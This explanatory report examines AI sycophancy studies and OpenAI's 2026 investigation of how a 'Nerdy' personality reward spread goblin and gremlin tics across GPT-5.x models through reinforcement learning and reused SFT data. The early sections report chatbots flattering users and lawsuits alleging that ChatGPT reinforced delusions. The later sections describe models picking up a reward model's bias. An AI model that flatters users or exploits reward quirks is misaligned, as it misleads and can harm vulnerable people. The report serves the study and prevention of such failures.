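When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's personality, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. The company soon made GPT-5 warmer too, and said it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

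Those users' objections are evidence of more than how well flattery works. A person who is grieving or frightened may need acknowledgement before advice, and a curt answer can be useless to them even if it is correct. Lambert raises the possibility that the April update made ChatGPT a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate.

Cheng's first experiment suggests that warmth and flattery can be separated. The researchers wrote each response in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship. A chatbot could therefore tell someone kindly that they owe a friend an apology. Training a model to do this may be harder. In an experiment that Bhattacharjee's team cites, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm can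 make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Yang and colleagues mention several lawsuits against OpenAI involving reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. The teenager's parents allege that heightened sycophancy was a design feature of ChatGPT. Experiments designed to keep participants safe can't show whether the allegations in these lawsuits are true. The April update was available for only a few days, so claims about longer periods of use must concern other versions too.

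Independent tests suggest that newer models still have the problem. GPT-5 was among the 11 models in the *Science* study, according to The Decoder, but the averages above don't show its individual result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users with their own personalities and histories. The messages were written to invite agreement. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Even a conversation with a different invented user raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy only in some cases. This result suggests that the effect may be broader, though messages designed to provoke sycophancy can't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

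Their grader also records when a model strongly challenges a user who is right. A test that only penalizes agreement would give its best score to a model that argues with everyone, so a developer who wants a model to be both honest and pleasant needs prompts from both users who are right and users who are wrong.

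## ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026: a personality reward that spread goblins

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI could name only likely causes for the flattery. A year later, it traced another fault to one particular reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. An occasional mention does little harm, but the habit reached users who had never chosen the setting it came from, and a more harmful habit could spread the same way.

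### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its responses for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52%.

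OpenAI was not especially alarmed. A rare word can become nearly three times as common without many people noticing. If one response in 10,000 had contained "goblin" before, fewer than three in 10,000 would have contained it afterwards. The actual rates are unknown, and Bogdanovici's *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists them among the figures missing from OpenAI's account.

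By the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, some users were complaining that goblins turned up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI investigated again and this time found a cause. But GPT-5.5, released in April, mentioned the creatures even more. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) quotes users whose coding agents kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

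Arena, which runs the public leaderboard, confirmed the trend with a plot of creature words in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post that quotes Arena's statement, also describes an attempt to reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins in ten responses about fantasy and adventure. The post took these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, but OpenAI soon gave an explanation that implicated RLHF.

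The test was too small and too unlike ordinary use. If a habit appears in one response in a hundred, a sample of ten won't include it about 90% of the time, and a one-word answer is too short to contain a metaphor.

### Finding the reward

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which placed a set of style instructions before the conversation. The instructions for "Nerdy" asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 27 times its share. All the other responses together made up 97.5% of the total and produced 33.3% of the mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is

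(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions, on average, as any other response.

The instructions invite whimsy, which could account for some of this, but they explain the growth poorly unless OpenAI rewrote them between models. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, citing OpenAI's chart, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% (about fortyfold) under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly. Mentions fell under Efficient and Professional.

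OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

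An unbiased reward would favour creatures in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the datasets were independent, an unbiased reward would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. Picking the most suspicious of several rewards makes a lucky result more likely. With ten unbiased rewards, the chance that at least one would reach 16 is about one in eight. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the usage figures had already pointed to the same personality.

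The comparison holds the task constant but not the rest of the response. A response that mentions a goblin may also have livelier jokes, and those may have raised its reward. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the response again, much as other researchers have tested reward models for style bias, but it doesn't report doing this. It also doesn't say whether people or a model supplied the judgements behind the reward, so the popular theory that a few annotators loved goblins remains a guess.

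A modest preference for goblins in the reward could have been enough to turn an occasional joke into a tic, without much effect on the average score. To illustrate with invented settings, if β is 0.1 in the KL-penalised objective and a rare kind of response scores 0.37 higher than the alternatives, the best policy writes it about 40 times as often.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

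A personality is a set of text instructions, and the same weights produce the response with or without them. An update that makes the model more likely to mention goblins under the Nerdy instructions can therefore make it more likely to mention them under other prompts too, unless something in training teaches it to respond differently in the two cases.

The same proportional rise can look very different to different users. Suppose Nerdy responses mention a goblin once in 100 and other responses once in 7,800. If both rates grow tenfold, Nerdy users see a goblin in one of every 10 responses, and other users see one in every 780. A team that looked only at the default setting could easily miss the early signs of the rise.

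The pattern is less even in the released models than in the training samples, with rises of 3,881% and 265%. Users of each personality ask for different things, and later training may also have changed the rates. The habit seems to have appeared most under instructions that called for a playful tone, while a request for businesslike prose may have been enough to suppress it.

OpenAI thinks the habit then also spread from one model to the next through SFT data. If some of the SFT examples come from an older model and mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them without any reward. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words.

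Imitation alone tends to reproduce the rate in the examples, so the habit grows only if something else raises that rate. Suppose a model starts with one creature per 1,000 responses and the reward triples that. If the next model learns from those responses, it starts at three per 1,000, and the same reward takes it to nine. A third model would reach 27. If the reward were removed after the first model, the second and third would stay at about three.

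The evidence is stronger for some links in this explanation than for others.

| Link | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward encouraged creature words | Creature responses scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | That this preference drove the growth in mentions |
| The habit spread during reinforcement learning | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy instructions | That the Nerdy reward caused the rise in both |
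| Reused responses passed it on | Many SFT examples for GPT-5.5 contained the words | That the examples came from this loop and raised the rate further |

The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, then again with the reward but without the creature examples. OpenAI reports neither run. Such runs are expensive, and few companies would pay for them to explain why a model mentions goblins. Without these results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the habit came from the instructions, the reward or the SFT data, as Bogdanovici also points out.

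The reward also can't explain why the model first used the word "goblin", since a reward can only reinforce words the model already produces. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

### Other habits that training may have spread

The best-known earlier case is the word "delve". *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Juzek and Ward, who identified 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 used more than human writers did. Juzek and Ward's comparisons between models made preference training a plausible cause, but an exploratory study with people did not establish the mechanism. Unlike Juzek and Ward, OpenAI could inspect its own rewards.

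These words also get into text that people publish. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. A new model trained on recent writing may therefore pick up an older model's habits, even if its developers never reuse the older model's responses directly. This would be similar to OpenAI's loop, but slower and much harder to trace.

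ChatGPT had another verbal habit in March 2026, alongside the goblins. In that month's release notes, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The notes don't give a cause, so it is unclear whether a reward produced this habit too.

Training a model for a style can affect its accuracy as well as its vocabulary. Wu and colleagues report that in the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, although scores on standard benchmarks held up. The experiment didn't use OpenAI's kind of personality reward, but it is a good reason to test factual accuracy after changing a model's tone.

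### Four remedies at different depths

OpenAI used four remedies. The quick ones changed how it presented a finished model, while the slower ones changed what later models would learn.

| Remedy | When it takes effect | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Codex not to mention creatures | As soon as Codex uses the new instructions | The habit in the model's weights |
| Retire the Nerdy personality | As soon as users move to another one | The habit under other personalities |
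| Remove the reward for creature words | In later training | Habits already learned or present in the examples |
| Filter creature words from training data | In later training | Tics that the filter doesn't list |

The instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which Willison (2026) reproduces, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". It makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command for launching Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. Arena recorded mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.5's responses with no such instruction in place.

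Adding instructions takes little effort but can have side effects. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" in all ten trials without a system prompt and "good" in all ten with the Codex prompt. That prompt contains many other instructions, so the ban on creatures may not have caused the change.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, the overall rate would have fallen by about two thirds. The remaining third did not depend on Nerdy being switched on. The retirement also removed a style that some users had chosen. In the release note, reproduced by devicebase, OpenAI told them that the change would "simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins.

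Removing the reward and filtering the data work best together. In the invented example above, if a developer removes the reward but keeps the old responses, the next model starts at three creatures per 1,000. If the developer filters the responses but keeps the reward, the next model starts at one per 1,000 and ends up at three again.

A filter based on words alone would also remove good examples. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and a children's story may well need an ogre. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how often a pattern occurs and how often it is unwarranted. If 12 responses in 1,000 mention a frog and ten of them answer questions about frogs, the pattern occurs in 1.2% of responses but is unwarranted in only 0.2%. Someone has to read the responses to measure the unwarranted rate.

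Both deeper remedies came too late for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. The model never had a Nerdy setting for users, but it still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added the instruction. Repeating part of the training to remove a harmless joke would have been hard to justify. If the habit had been dangerous, OpenAI could have had to choose between delaying the model and relying on a prompt to contain the problem.

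OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether the deeper remedies worked. Bogdanovici predicts that another stylistic marker would replace the goblins. That could happen if the reward still favours whatever made goblins score well, so a developer should look for new tics as well as count the old ones.

### Records that make a habit traceable

OpenAI could find the responsible reward because it could still match responses from training with their scores. A single combined score would have been much less useful, because a loss from another reward could have hidden the gain from mentioning goblins. Teams should record each reward's score separately, along with the reward's weight and the prompts it applied to.

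The SFT data needs a similar history. For each generated example, a team can record which model wrote it, under which instructions, and which reward helped select it. Searching for everything selected with the Nerdy reward would then find examples that mention pigeons or show habits nobody had noticed yet, while searching for "goblin" finds only the examples with that word.

The records should also link each reward and dataset to the models trained on it, including models still in training. When an audit finds a bad reward, the team can then see which training runs it has affected. Such records would not have undone the training GPT-5.5 had already completed, but with them OpenAI could have expected goblins before its employees noticed them in Codex. This information should also stay with each example when it is rewritten, because an example written by one model and polished by another can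 still mention pigeons after the record of its origin is lost.

Before a release, a team could compare word frequencies in the new and old models' responses to the same prompts, separately for each personality. The comparison should cover every word, because nobody would have thought to watch for "raccoon". OpenAI's first check, in November, included goblins only because one researcher had noticed a few. Many of the differences will be harmless, so people will have to read examples of the largest ones and check whether any reward gives unusually high scores to responses containing those words. OpenAI says its investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour.
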